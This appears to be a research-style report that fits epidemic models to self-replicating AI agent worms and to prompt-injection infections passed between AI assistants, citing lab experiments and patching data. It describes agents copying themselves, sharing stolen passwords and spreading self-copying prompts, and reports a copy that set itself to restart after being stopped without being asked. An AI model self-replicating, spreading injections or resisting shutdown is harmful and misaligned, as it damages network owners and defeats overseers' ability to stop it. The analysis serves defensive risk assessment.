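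Hardware limits reduce the number of devices that could pass a worm on. The device tests by Zhou and Freeman suggest that few machines are safe merely because they are unfamiliar to the model, but a device that can run a model can't necessarily run one good enough to spread a worm. Saxton put a 1-billion-parameter model on the cheap computer that controls the lights at home and gave it a list of three devices it was allowed to use. The model tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and does not exist. This was one evening's informal test, but it suggests that a count of devices able to run some model would overstate the number that could pass a worm on.

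A larger pool of susceptible hosts raises the ceiling and also speeds up early growth.

### Reasoning time as a latent period

In the logistic equation, each newly infected machine starts infecting others at once. Many diseases instead have a latent period, a delay before an infected person can pass the disease on. For measles, this lasts several days. Epidemiologists usually model the delay by adding a fourth group, exposed hosts, which have the infection but can't yet spread it. Hosts then go from susceptible to exposed to infectious to removed, which gives the SEIR model its name.

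*Modeling complex systems* (2021) gives the equations as

ds/dt = −β s i

de/dt = β s i − σ e

di/dt = σ e − α i

Here s, e and i are the shares of hosts that are susceptible, exposed and infectious. β corresponds to the contact rate K in the earlier equations, and α to the removal rate g. Exposed hosts become infectious at rate σ, so the average latent period is 1/σ. *Coalescent Inference for Epidemics with Latent Periods* (2025) defines the same four groups but moves hosts between them one at a time and at random, which suits a small network better than smooth curves do.

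A latent period lengthens the doubling time because most infections in a growing outbreak are recent, so many infected hosts cannot yet infect others. *Epidemic spreading* (2020) shows that this slows growth in any outbreak that can spread at all, but leaves the final size unchanged. In an example from *Stochastic approach to epidemic spreading* (2020), the infection rate is three times the recovery rate, and the latent period is as long as the infectious period. The latent period makes the epidemic curve flatter, but the area under it stays the same. With those values, the early doubling time works out to about 2.7 times as long as without a latent period.

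The exposed state in the SEIR model best fits a machine where a new copy of the adaptive worm has just started. That machine has the worm, but it can't infect anything until the copy has worked through a first target, which took hundreds of requests to the language model in the 33-machine experiment. Most of the worm's reasoning happens before an infection, while a copy on one machine studies another, but the machine under study fits the exposed state less well. Most attempts fail and leave the target as susceptible as before, and the SEIR model has no route from exposed back to susceptible.

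The SEIR equations still don't fit a reasoning agent exactly. They assume an exposed host has the same chance of becoming infectious in each minute it waits, so a few hosts hardly wait at all. A reasoning agent needs some minimum time to finish reasoning. For the same average wait, a fixed delay slows early growth more than the equations predict. The agent also has to reason about each later target, whereas the SEIR model has only one wait, at the beginning.

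The worm's slow pace on the 33-machine network is fairly good evidence that reasoning slows an outbreak. Guan and colleagues expect the delay to shrink as hardware and models improve, so a latent period measured in 2026 could soon be an overestimate.

Counts of infected machines are a poor way to detect a latent period. According to *Modeling complex systems*, any SEIR model has a three-group counterpart with no exposed group but the same early growth rate and final size. The two differ only in later timing, and ordinary variation between hosts would hide the difference. To tell a worm that waits from one that infects slowly, investigators would need to know when each machine caught the worm and when it first passed the worm on.

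Malware researchers have published SEIR-type models for many years, with extra groups for quarantined, vaccinated or carrier machines, but there is little evidence that these models work. Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues (2022) reviewed this literature in *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models* and found that almost all of it was theoretical. The one earlier study they found that used real malware traces fitted a simpler model with no latent period.

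### A contact rate that keeps changing

Even WannaCry, which did no reasoning, did not have a constant contact rate. Chernikova and colleagues examined 15 records of WannaCry attacks on vulnerable Windows machines in a virtual environment. By their measure, the gaps between attempts varied about 50% more than they would have if each infected machine had made attempts at a constant average rate.

One model of WannaCry's spread adds a dormant state, in which an infected machine stops spreading the worm for a while and then resumes. This model fitted the WannaCry records better than three standard models, none of which allows for pauses. In its equations a dormant machine can't recover, so pauses delay infections without reducing the number each machine causes. The records come from a single local network, so they can't show whether WannaCry behaved the same way across the internet.

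With an adaptive worm, the rate can change for more reasons, one of which is that some targets are much harder than others. In the 33-machine experiment, the ten easiest machines accounted for 18% of the worm's attempts and 42% of its takeovers, while the six hardest accounted for 31% of the attempts and 6% of the takeovers. Easy machines tend to fall first, so the average success rate drops as an outbreak goes on. The factor (1 − a) in the logistic equation allows for fewer machines being left, but not for those machines being harder to take over.

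(The same results list 996 attempts and 337 takeovers, which is a success rate of 34%, not the 44% that Guan and colleagues give elsewhere. The higher figure may leave out attempts in which the worm never identified the weakness. On this count the worm made about 66 attempts in an average run, which is still under ten a day.)

Learning, by contrast, could make a forecast based on the first few days too low. Nolan reported gains from notes left by earlier copies. If those gains carried over to spreading, later generations would have a higher contact rate than earlier ones.

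Computing power can raise or lower the contact rate. Capturing a machine with a powerful graphics processor may speed up all the worm's copies, while capturing a weak device adds a copy that needs processing time from another machine. Only five of the 33 machines simulated ones with suitable processors, and setting up a copy with its own language model on them succeeded in 69% of attempts, compared with 94% for an ordinary copy. A worm like this one would probably add machines that need computing power faster than machines that supply it, so the contact rate might rise sharply when the worm captures a powerful machine and then decline.

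The removal rate may not be constant either. In two runs, a copy set itself to restart after being stopped, although nobody had asked it to. If that were common, some machines that defenders thought they had dealt with would become infectious again.

The change could be even larger from one outbreak to the next, because newer models replicate much more reliably. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* mentions a public simulator of a worst-case outbreak in its account of Palisade's tests. A simulator that used success rates from a year earlier would already be badly out of date.

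Epidemiologists can handle a changing transmission rate by letting β vary over time, as *Coalescent Inference for Epidemics with Latent Periods* does. This works well for describing past epidemics, but a forecast requires specifying in advance how the rate will change, and nobody has the data to do that for an adaptive worm.

### Copies that learn from one another

When copies of the worm act independently, their successes and failures tend to balance out, so a large outbreak closely follows the average. If copies share what they find, a single discovery can help all of them at once, and the outbreak's course may depend on whether and when one of them makes it.

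The clearest example is a run that Guan and colleagues left out of their main results. They had accidentally included a configuration file with the administrator passwords for the whole test network. The worm found the passwords, its copies shared them, and it spread much faster than in the other runs. After 80 hours the researchers stopped the copies by hand but missed one, which still had the passwords and set off a second wave.

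Excluding the run was reasonable, because the passwords were there by mistake and the worm found nothing like them in any other run. But real organisations also make mistakes with passwords. Neither an average over 15 ordinary runs nor a single accident can show how often an outbreak would take off like this.

The second wave also challenges the usual assumption about removal. In an ordinary epidemic model, cutting the number of infected machines to one returns the outbreak to its starting point, but this outbreak restarted from a copy that had far more information than the original. Defenders would have needed to invalidate the passwords as well as stop the copies.

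The number of takeovers also varied more across the 15 ordinary runs than it would have if infections were independent. Guan and colleagues report an average of 23.1 takeovers, with a spread of 3.9. If each machine had fallen independently, as often as it did in the published results, the spread would have been roughly 2.2. Shared information could explain the difference, but so could early luck, as in any epidemic, because a worm that takes over its first few machines quickly has more copies working for the rest of the week.

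Copies also reserved targets so that no two attacked the same machine at once. Early in an outbreak, this should make infections rise faster than a model of independent copies predicts. Sharing information could also slow the spread if one copy wrongly told the rest that a target was not worth trying. The experiment did not measure how often that happened.

### Why did the growth look linear?

Growth is exponential only if each copy keeps finding new victims at about the same rate. On the 33-machine network, the worm instead gained roughly 3.3 machines a day for five days. If individual runs grew at that steady pace, one copy added 3.3 machines a day at the start, and 17 copies together added no more than that once they held half the network, so the rate per copy fell about 17-fold. Averaging the runs may have exaggerated the fall, but one that large needs an explanation. Guan and colleagues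 explain why growth slowed towards the end, but not why it was linear before that.

**The small network** accounts for only part of the 17-fold drop. When half the machines have the worm, the factor (1 − a) has fallen to one half, which leaves most of the drop unexplained. The network's size does help explain the later slowdown. Once more than half the machines have copies, copies outnumber free targets, and with one copy per target, some have nothing to attack.

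**Shared processors** could also have straightened the curve, because the pool could handle only about ten requests at once for each outbreak, however many machines the worm captured. But if each copy makes one request at a time, as Guan and colleagues describe, the pool would not have been full until there were about ten copies, around the third day. Processors slow down somewhat before they are full, so sharing might have mattered earlier, but it seems unlikely to have held back an outbreak with only three or four copies.

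**Uneven difficulty** has the most direct evidence. As the copies took over the easy machines, their number grew but the remaining targets got harder, and the two trends could have roughly cancelled out. This explanation also fits the middle of the week better than the beginning, when most of the easy machines were still available.

A long latent period could have made growth linear for the first day or two. Until the first copy's offspring had infected their own first targets, only the first copy was producing new infections, and it would have done so at a steady pace. After that, an SEIR model also predicts exponential growth.

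Copies seem to have made fewer attempts a day as the outbreak grew, as well as failing more often. If the average curve is right, an average run had 66 attempts over about 85 copy-days (a copy-day is one copy running for one day), so each copy averaged less than one attempt a day. The first copy must have made at least three a day to keep up the early pace. Copies may have been waiting for processors, spending longer on difficult machines or running out of targets, and some may have stopped working.

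The published data can't show how much each cause contributed, because the network, the pool of processors and the range of difficulty were nearly the same in all 15 runs. The run with the leaked passwords comes closest to a comparison. The worm spread quickly in that run on a network of the same size, so a small network alone does not make a worm slow. But a known password makes a machine easier to take over and also reduces the number of requests to the language model, so even that run can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of processing power.

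Fitting a model to each run would show whether averaging had straightened the curve. To separate the other causes, researchers would have to change one at a time. Until then, it would be unwise to assume that an outbreak on a larger network would also grow linearly. With more targets and computing power that grew along with the worm, the same agent might spread exponentially, though perhaps with a long doubling time.

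### When the agent does not want every machine

Someone might give an agent a narrower goal than taking over as many machines as possible, such as reaching one company's research files. The agent could then skip most of the machines it could infect. The assumption of uniform mixing fails too, because the chance of infection depends on what a machine holds or leads to, as well as on whether the agent can reach it.

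The number of infected machines was never a very good measure of harm. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline hit one company and shut down its fuel pipeline for several days. Chernikova and colleagues list both as self-propagating malware, although people directed the Colonial Pipeline intrusion. A selective agent could need little human effort, like WannaCry, and infect few machines, like the Colonial Pipeline attack.

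No one has published measurements of a worm like this. Guan and colleagues raise the possibility that state attackers could use one to keep access to chosen targets, but they did not test it. The Hugging Face intrusion gives some indirect support, since the agents targeted one organisation for a narrow purpose, but it isn't evidence of how such a goal would change a growth curve.

A flat infection curve can mean several things, which makes it hard for defenders to interpret. *Toward a Theory of Cyber Attacks* (2019) describes a simulated game in which an attacker wants a certain number of machines. The malware samples that the defender collects during the spread affect the chance of detection. The game ends when the attacker either gives up or has enough machines. New infections stop in both cases, so someone watching only the number of infected machines could not tell which side had won.

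### What attacker-defender games add

Games of this kind model two sides that respond to each other instead of assuming a fixed contact rate, which makes them better suited to an agent that chooses its targets. Their results depend heavily on the rules and values researchers choose, so they are more useful for comparing defences than for predicting the size of an outbreak.

*GTI-mSEMP Framework* (2026) presents an epidemic model in which the attacker and defender both decide where to spend limited resources. In one simulation, they have equal budgets, but each unit of the attacker's effort counts for more. The infection never dies out but settles at a steady level, with about 100 machines still infected after 150 steps. The defender avoids a collapse by gradually moving resources between parts of the network instead of reacting sharply at every step. The infection curve stays flat only as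 long as the defender keeps adjusting its defenses.

*Strategic Attack & Defense in Security Diffusion Games* (2018) examines the order in which an attacker compromises machines. The defender first decides how to distribute protection across the network, and the attacker sees that choice before picking a sequence of targets. The attacker can compromise a machine faster if they already hold more of its neighbours. Protecting one machine therefore also slows attacks on the machines around it, an effect that a model with a single contact rate would not capture.

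The paper proves that finding the best sequence is NP-complete for networks in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This gives defenders only limited reassurance, because an attacker may do well enough with a sequence that is good but not the best, and the defender faces the same difficulty in working out which attack to prepare for.

Few organisations have the time or money to run every detection tool on everything. If they always run the same ones, attackers can aim at whatever those tools tend to miss. *Game-Theoretic Malware Detection* (2020) models a defender who instead chooses tools at random, with the odds set in advance to allow for an attacker who will respond to them.

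That model is about a person uploading a malicious file, but its reasoning applies fairly well to worms. A worm with a fixed attack can't respond to a predictable defence unless its author planned for it, whereas an adaptive worm may learn from a failed attempt and share what it learned with the other copies. Varying the defensive tools would make that information less reliable, but it wouldn't help with a weakness that none of the tools can detect.

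## What do epidemic models say about infections passed between AI assistants?

Clearing an AI assistant's memory can remove an infection that spreads as text, but it doesn't make the assistant immune, so the infection can return. One group of researchers used epidemiologists' standard model for this kind of infection to project that it could level off at about 95% of the assistants on a large platform. Their arithmetic is right, but the projection depends heavily on two numbers they assumed.

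### Infection without immunity

In the susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) model, a host that recovers can catch the same infection again. *Networking* (2011), a review of networks from the viewpoint of statistical physics, gives computer viruses as an example, and Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani called SIS the standard model for them. SIS also suits AI assistants, because an assistant that has been reset still runs the same language model and reads the same kinds of messages.

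If a is the infected share, K the contact rate and g the removal rate, then

da/dt = K a (1 − a) − g a

The outbreak grows if K is larger than g, as in the other models. It stops growing when new infections balance removals, which happens when K(1 − a) = g. The infected share at that point is the endemic level:

a = 1 − g/K = 1 − 1/R

With an R of 2, half the hosts are infected at any moment. With an R of 5, 80% are, as in IBM's virus model of the 1990s. An R of 20 gives 95%, and doubling R to 40 adds only 2.5 percentage points. So when R is very high, a defence that halves it makes little difference to the share of hosts infected.

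### Morris II and other early work

*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) describes Morris II, the first well-known infection of this type, named after the 1988 Morris worm. It spread among AI email assistants that the researchers had built in a laboratory, reaching a new assistant about once in every five emails the assistants wrote. A later review, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), stresses that this showed feasibility and that the worm was not seen on public email systems.

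One in five is the success rate per email, so to get a contact rate, a modeler would also need to know how many emails assistants write per day and how many of the recipients have a vulnerable assistant. Cohen and colleagues also built a filter that caught every worm message in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of ordinary ones, so most of its alarms would be false if worm messages were very rare.

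*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) showed similar spread inside small groups of connected agents. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) modeled the spread with an SIS equation and simulated up to a million agents chatting in random pairs. The infection could pass only from the agent asking questions to the one answering, so an infected agent could spread it in about half of its chats. If β is the chance of infection in one of those chats and γ is the chance of recovery per round, the contact rate is β/2 and the infected share of agents settles at 1 − 2γ/β. The infection dies out if β is no more than 2γ.

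In the simulation, nearly all of the million agents were infected after 27 to 31 rounds. If transmission is certain and no agent recovers, the equation predicts that half the agents will be infected after 2 × ln(1,000,000), or about 28 rounds. A billion agents would take only 14 more rounds. The simulation fits the equation well, but the researchers paired the agents at random, so it could not test whether real assistants mix that way.

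Later evidence is slightly closer to real use. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) cites an OpenAI report that self-copying messages emerged while the company was training its models against attacks. OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tools.

### The AgentWorm projection

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a self-copying attack on assistants running OpenClaw in an isolated network. The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials, with rates from 40% to 84% depending on the language model. They then projected how the attack would spread among 40,000 assistants, roughly the number of active OpenClaw installations.

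The projection counts time in interaction cycles. In each cycle, every assistant contacts k others, and an infected one passes on the infection with probability p, the measured success rate. People reset a share c of the infected assistants per cycle. Early on, each infected assistant causes k × p new infections per cycle, so without resets the total would grow by a factor of 1 + k × p. The SIS equation needs continuous rates, which come from taking logarithms:

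K = ln(1 + k × p)

g = −ln(1 − c)

For Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant of the five models, p is 0.40. With k set to 5, each infected assistant infects two more per cycle, so the total triples and K is ln 3, or 1.10. If people reset 5% of infected assistants per cycle, g is 0.051, R is about 21, and the endemic level is 95%.

The same steps give the results for the other models:

| Model | Success rate | New infections per cycle | R with 5% reset | Endemic level with 5% reset | Endemic level with 50% reset |
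|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.40 | 2.0 | 21 | 95% | 37% |
| GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super | 0.56 | 2.8 | 26 | 96% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.78 | 3.9 | 31 | 97% | 56% |
| Minimax-M2.5 | 0.84 | 4.2 | 32 | 97% | 58% |

These match the ranges that Zhang and colleagues report, including 37% to 58% when people reset half the infected assistants every cycle. The researchers conclude that more frequent cleanup alone cannot prevent a large outbreak.

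The paper's equations don't quite support that. The endemic level falls to zero once g is at least as large as K, which means resetting 67% of infected assistants per cycle for Kimi-K2.5 and 81% for Minimax-M2.5. Whether anyone could do that depends on how long a cycle lasts, which the paper doesn't say. Resetting two thirds of infected assistants might be possible every week, but not every minute by hand.

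The speed of the outbreak has the same problem. With Minimax-M2.5, the infection gets close to its endemic level in seven or eight cycles, which could take minutes or months depending on how long a cycle lasts.

### Two quantities with one label

Zhang and colleagues use R0, the usual symbol for the reproduction number, for both K/g, which ranges from 21 to 32, and k × p, which ranges from 2.0 to 4.2. They label k × p as R0 on their graphs "for conciseness".

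The smaller number counts the infections one assistant causes in a single cycle. A reproduction number counts all the infections it causes before somebody resets it, and with 5% reset per cycle that takes 20 cycles on average. (Two per cycle for 20 cycles would make 40, not 21. The logarithm lowers K because new infections in the continuous model start spreading at once, so a smaller rate produces the same growth.)

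Multiplying contacts per cycle (k) by the success rate (p) leaves out removal, so k × p can't show whether an outbreak will grow. With one contact per cycle and a success rate of 63%, k × p is 0.63, but if people reset 5% of infected assistants per cycle, R is about 9.5 and the infection spreads. With Kimi-K2.5 and five contacts per cycle, k × p is 2.0, but the outbreak dies out if people reset 70% of infected assistants per cycle.

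### Measured and assumed inputs

The success rates come from experiments that allowed the attack several attempts on each target. On the first attempt, the attack succeeded against Kimi-K2.5 22% of the time. At that success rate, Kimi-K2.5's endemic level would be about 7% instead of 37% with a 50% reset rate, but it would still be 93% with a 5% reset rate.

The success rate could also understate how often assistants infect each other. Zhang and colleagues counted a trial as a success only if the assistant also carried out a harmful action, which it doesn't have to do to infect others. Kimi-K2.5 passed the message on in 55% of trials.

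The five contacts per cycle and the 5% reset share are assumptions, but the researchers did find that no assistant got rid of the infection by itself in 90 trials, each with five restarts. This suggests that removal depends entirely on people or outside software, but it doesn't show how often they would step in. The researchers accept that real spread would probably be slower than in their tests, because real channels are busier and a person might notice.

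Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, argue that a one-step success rate is not enough to calculate a reproduction number (R). In their model, R is the number of times an affected agent hands its work to another before it recovers, multiplied by the chance that the other agent adopts the bad behaviour. They measured something close to that chance. Agents from four models took harmful actions in 0% to 5% of normal tasks and in 40% to 95% of tasks taken over from a misbehaving agent. The number of handoffs depends on how an organisation has set up its agents. If R is below 1, an outbreak that starts with one agent has an expected size of 1/(1 − R) agents in total, or ten when R is 0.9.

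Wu and colleagues also warn that shared instructions and model versions make failures cluster, which affects how far an infection with a 40% success rate can spread. The SIS model used in the projection assumes that each contact with an infected assistant has an independent 40% chance of passing on the infection. Only 8% of assistants would then resist five such contacts in a row, and nearly all would be infected eventually. But if the same 60% of assistants refused every time, the infected share could never exceed 40%.

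### Do assistants mix evenly?

Zhang and colleagues assume that every assistant has the same number of contacts. The best evidence on real contacts comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

Agents sampled in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) had an average of 4.2 connections. This doesn't support the value chosen for k, because it counts all the partners an agent had, whereas k is the number an agent contacts in each cycle. An assistant with four partners can't infect 21 others, however long it stays infected. The sample was also small, at roughly 380 agents judging from its published density, so it may have missed many connections. Counting messages instead of partners gives a much higher number, about 100 comments for each agent that commented, based on figures in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026).

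Agents also vary widely around the average. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that a small group of agents started an exceptionally large number of interactions. *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks* (2026) found that such agents hold the network together.

Well-connected agents matter even more when reinfection is possible, as in the SIS model. *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* (2010) shows that the largest hub in this model can keep an infection going by itself once the spreading rate exceeds 1/√(its number of connections), which is 0.05 for a hub with 400 connections. The hub infects its neighbours, which reinfect it after it is cleaned. The paper attributes the vanishing threshold to this effect rather than to the scale-free pattern itself, correcting the earlier explanation by Pastor-Satorras and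 Vespignani.

*Halting viruses in scale-free networks* considers treating the hubs first. That may be harder on Moltbook, where *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* found no stable set of central agents.

Some contacts may also be unplanned. Wu and colleagues examined software for testing AI agents and found that information could pass between some runs that were supposed to be separate.

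### A measured outbreak

*Share-Borne AI Virus* records who infected whom, which the AgentWorm projection does not. The researchers simulated groups of 30 people, each with an AI assistant that kept a private memory. The assistants never talked to each other, but they read and wrote documents that their users shared. The researchers planted three infected documents in each group and ran 12 simulations, using four language models.

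The infection reached between 60% and 100% of the assistants. Those infected early each infected between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average, depending on the model. These averages aren't comparable with the much higher figure of 21. Each infection has only one source, so in a closed group the average over all infected assistants can't reach 1, and the average for early cases can't be far above 1. The same infection might have a higher reproduction number in a larger population.

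In the researchers' main tests, assistants running DeepSeek-V4-Pro caught the infection every time they read an infected document, while those running Kimi-K2.6 caught it 76% of the time. Yet Kimi-K2.6 had the higher early reproduction number, 2.1 compared with 1.6 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, largely because one assistant infected 19 others. Chance and document sharing mattered more than the success rate, as Wu and colleagues would expect. Kimi-K2.6 had only 25 early infections, so the ranking could easily change in a repeat experiment.

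Spread was very uneven. 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the top 20% caused 69% of the infections. The number of infected assistants grew at a roughly constant rate of about one every two time steps. The researchers attribute this to how rarely assistants came across an infected document. The groups were also so small that the three initial infections could double little more than three times.

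Some evidence suggests that resistance lasts. One assistant running GPT-5.6 Luna read six infected versions of documents without becoming infected. If each reading had carried an independent 69% chance of infection, the average for that model, the chance of avoiding infection all six times would have been less than one in a thousand. This is only one case, but it is what one would expect if some assistants refuse consistently.

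The documents also kept the infection going. One document directly infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps. Resetting every assistant would not end such an outbreak, because the next person to open the document could restart it. The SIS model does not include documents, so it would need a second population of infected files with its own removal rate.

### When one company can change every assistant

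In the SIS model, people reset assistants one at a time. But thousands of assistants may depend on one company's AI model, and that company can change the behavior of all of them within hours.

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied ideas that agents persuade one another to adopt and pass on. They found that a brief warning in an agent's standing instructions made it almost completely immune, and that the most advanced models tended to be less susceptible, with some exceptions. They call the risk "real but currently limited".

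Zhang and colleagues had less success with warnings. Their most specific warning cut the average attack success rate from 65% to 37%. In their SIS model with 5% reset, that would lower the endemic level only from about 96% to 95%. The two studies used different attacks, so a company could not be sure which result it would get.

If a change to the AI model stopped all new infections, infected assistants would stay infected until somebody reset them. At a reset rate of 5% per cycle, halving their number would take about 14 cycles. If the company instead reset every assistant at once without changing the AI model, the infected share would drop to zero, but one surviving message or document could restart the outbreak. In the AgentWorm projection, a single infection grows to half the endemic level in 7 to 10 cycles. The company would therefore need to change the AI model and reset every assistant.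 As with GitHub's withdrawal of Shai-Hulud packages, an epidemic model should treat this as a sudden change, here in both the contact rate and the number infected.

Some outbreaks also depend on another central point. The main attack in *Share-Borne AI Virus* relied on an outside server that the attacker had to keep running, so blocking access to that server would have stopped that version of the attack.

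No single company can do this for open-weight models such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5, which many firms host. A fix may not last either. *Share-Borne AI Virus* needed about 4,000 test jobs to develop an attack that worked on GPT-5.6 Luna, and concluded that a more resistant model makes an attack harder to find but does not rule one out.

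## Would patching still stop the spread?

Patching can stop a worm that relies on a few known flaws, if enough owners install the fixes in time. It would probably slow an adaptive worm but not stop it, because such a worm can also use weak passwords and bad settings, and each newly published flaw may give it another way in. Organisations took longer to install fixes in 2025 than in 2024, while attackers got faster.

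### How patching enters the equations

The standard model with immunity removes only infected machines. In a real outbreak, people also patch machines that the worm has not reached, which leaves it fewer to infect. Zou and colleagues' two-factor worm model adds this patching to the standard model, along with the congestion that the worm's own traffic causes.

The model sorts N machines into four groups. S machines are susceptible, I are infected and spreading the worm, R were infected until somebody cleaned or disconnected them, and Q got protection before the worm arrived. J is the number that have ever had the worm, so J = I + R. The equations are

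dS/dt = −β S I − dQ/dt

dI/dt = β S I − γ I

dR/dt = γ I

dQ/dt = μ S J

β = β₀ (1 − I/N)^η

Here γ is the removal rate, and β is the rate at which one infected machine infects a given susceptible one.

The equation for Q models patching as an epidemic of its own. Few people patch at first, because few have heard of the worm. As J rises, more people hear about it and protect their machines, at a speed set by μ. Patching slows again when few unprotected machines are left.

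The last equation covers congestion. The infection rate starts at β₀ and falls as more machines send out worm traffic, and η sets how sharply it falls. Zou and colleagues used an η of 3, so the rate drops to an eighth of its starting value when half the machines are infected.

For a population of a million machines, they set β₀ × N at 0.8, γ at 0.05 and μ × N at 0.06 per unit of time. By a rough calculation with those values, about three quarters of the machines eventually catch the worm, and people patch the other quarter before it reaches them. Without congestion, patching saves only about 8% of the machines, because the worm reaches most of them before people hear about it. Congestion therefore protects machines mainly by giving people time to patch them.

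Patching before an outbreak is far more effective. With these values the reproduction number starts at 0.8 / 0.05, or 16. It is proportional to the number of susceptible machines, so owners would need to have patched about 94% of them (1 − 1/16) to prevent an outbreak. If they had patched 90%, the reproduction number would still be 1.6, but the number of infected machines would take 25 times as long to double.

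### A better fit to Code Red

The two-factor model matches the drop in the number of machines spreading Code Red over several hours on the evening of 19 July 2001. In the model, the number of infected machines peaks when S falls to γ/β. After that, people remove infected machines faster than the worm infects new ones.

Zou and colleagues also simulated the outbreak with neither factor, with each one alone, and with both. The version with both matched the record of infected machines better than the version with neither. With both factors, growth began to slow when the worm had reached about 50% of the machines, compared with about 80% in the simple model. Results differed by at most 0.23% of the population across 100 runs, so chance does not explain the improvement.

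The better fit is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because Zou and colleagues chose the model's values to match the data, and a model with more adjustable values nearly always fits better. They acknowledge that forecasting a future worm would require a way to work out those values beforehand.

It is also unclear how much of the decline patching caused. A graph reproduced in the paper shows more than 150,000 of about 350,000 infected machines going quiet before midnight, but it does not separate patched machines from restarted or filtered ones. People may also have switched off their computers at the end of the working day.

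### Fixes that people did not install

Microsoft released a fix for the flaw behind WannaCry and NotPetya in March 2017, about two months before the first attack and more than three months before the second. Both worms still caused damage around the world, which Halstead and Righetti put at about $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya. WannaCry could have done much more harm if its creators had not accidentally included a way to switch it off, which stopped it after seven hours.

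Patching could not have stopped NotPetya completely. The malware reused stolen login details, so one unpatched computer could put patched ones at risk.

The patch window also leaves out the time before a flaw becomes public. The National Security Agency exploited this flaw for at least five years before a fix existed.

Some machines stay unpatched for a very long time, which lets old worms survive. In the months after July 2001, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory recorded attacks from 139,000 machines infected with Code Red, 125,000 with CodeRedII and 63,000 with Nimda. About 20,000 machines had two of these worms, and 1,000 had all three. Code Red kept returning partly because some infected machines with wrong clock settings kept spreading it after the others had stopped.

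Halstead and Righetti cite data from 2008 to 2014 on how long users took to install patches. Depending on the software, half of users had installed a patch after 15 to 268 days, and 90% after 129 to 799 days, so one in ten users of the most slowly patched program was still exposed after more than two years.

The two-factor model uses a single removal rate for everyone, which is a problem because prompt owners patch first, so the remaining machines increasingly belong to people who patch slowly or never. In 2021, for example, owners had patched 80% of Microsoft Exchange email servers ten days after a serious set of flaws became public. At that rate, about 2.5% would have remained unpatched by day 23, but nearly 8% did.

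The Exchange case also supports the two-factor model's assumption that people patch faster as an attack spreads. Halstead and Righetti think owners probably patched faster than usual because attackers were already exploiting the flaws.

### The patch window in 2025 and 2026

An epidemic model needs data on the share of machines that remain unpatched on a given day. Most published figures measure something else, such as how long an organisation takes to fix every affected machine.

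The best recent government figures come from *NIS Investments 2025* (Philippou, Komzaite-Kraujale and Skritaite, 2025), a report based on a survey of 1,080 professionals for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. In the survey, 28% of organisations took more than three months to patch critical flaws, and half named patching as a key challenge in meeting NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive. The true share of slow patchers could well be higher, because large companies made up 83% of the sample and respondents were describing their own organisations.

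Verizon, an American telecoms company that also sells security services, studied how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, as listed by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. CyberScoop reports that organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to fix a flaw completely rose from 32 days to 43. That median probably covers only the minority of flaws that organisations finished fixing. The data end in October 2025, as CPO Magazine points out, so they don't reflect the AI advances of 2026.

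Halstead and Righetti are more optimistic and think it plausible that owners of widely used software now install 90% of patches within two weeks to three months. Microsoft's figures for Windows show 80% to 90% installed after a month. These estimates could be compatible with Verizon's, because an organisation that has patched 95% of its computers has not fully fixed the flaw. The share of machines patched matters more for a worm's growth rate, but the unpatched 5% can still let a worm in, especially one that then collects passwords.

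The figures for attackers come mostly from security companies, which see the attacks on their own customers. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* cites figures from Google's threat researchers for the average time between a patch and the first known attack, which fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative number means attacks came before the patch. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) concludes that this now happens routinely.

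A few flaws that attackers used in secret for months can pull the average well below zero, even if attackers don't reach most flaws first. The average also leaves out flaws that nobody exploited. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) counts 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, about twice as many as in 2024 but equal to only 0.8% of the number disclosed.

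Rapid7, another security company, also used CISA's catalogue to measure how quickly attacks follow publication. The median time between a flaw's publication and its listing fell from 8.5 days to 5.0, and the mean from 61.0 days to 28.5. CISA lists a flaw only after it has evidence of exploitation, so the first attacks must have come before the listing.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
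|---|---|---|
| Average time from patch to first known attack | 63 days (2018) | −7 days (2025) |
| Median time from publication to listing by CISA | 8.5 days | 5.0 days |
| Median time to fix a listed flaw completely | 32 days | 43 days |
| Share of listed flaws that organisations fully fixed | 38% | 26% |

These numbers cover attacks of all kinds, most of which were not worms. A worm can't use an exploit until someone has written it, so the numbers give a rough idea of the earliest a worm might appear.

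In June 2026 CISA (2026) told US federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and put off the rest. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the new timetable, which allows three days to fix the most dangerous flaws. That limit may be practical, since CyberScoop reports that at one large agency CISA examined, only 1% of flaws fell under it and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Concentrating on a few flaws makes sense when attackers use so few. It could work less well against an adaptive worm, which might exploit a flaw that an agency had put off fixing.

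### Flaws newer than the model

The worm built by Guan and colleagues can exploit flaws published after its AI model's training ended. On the three machines with such flaws, it succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts, or 61%.

The worm succeeded in 15 of 17 attempts on one of the two machines with new flaws in Linux and 13 of 23 on the other. On the third machine, which had a flaw in a programming tool called Marimo, it succeeded in 13 of 27.

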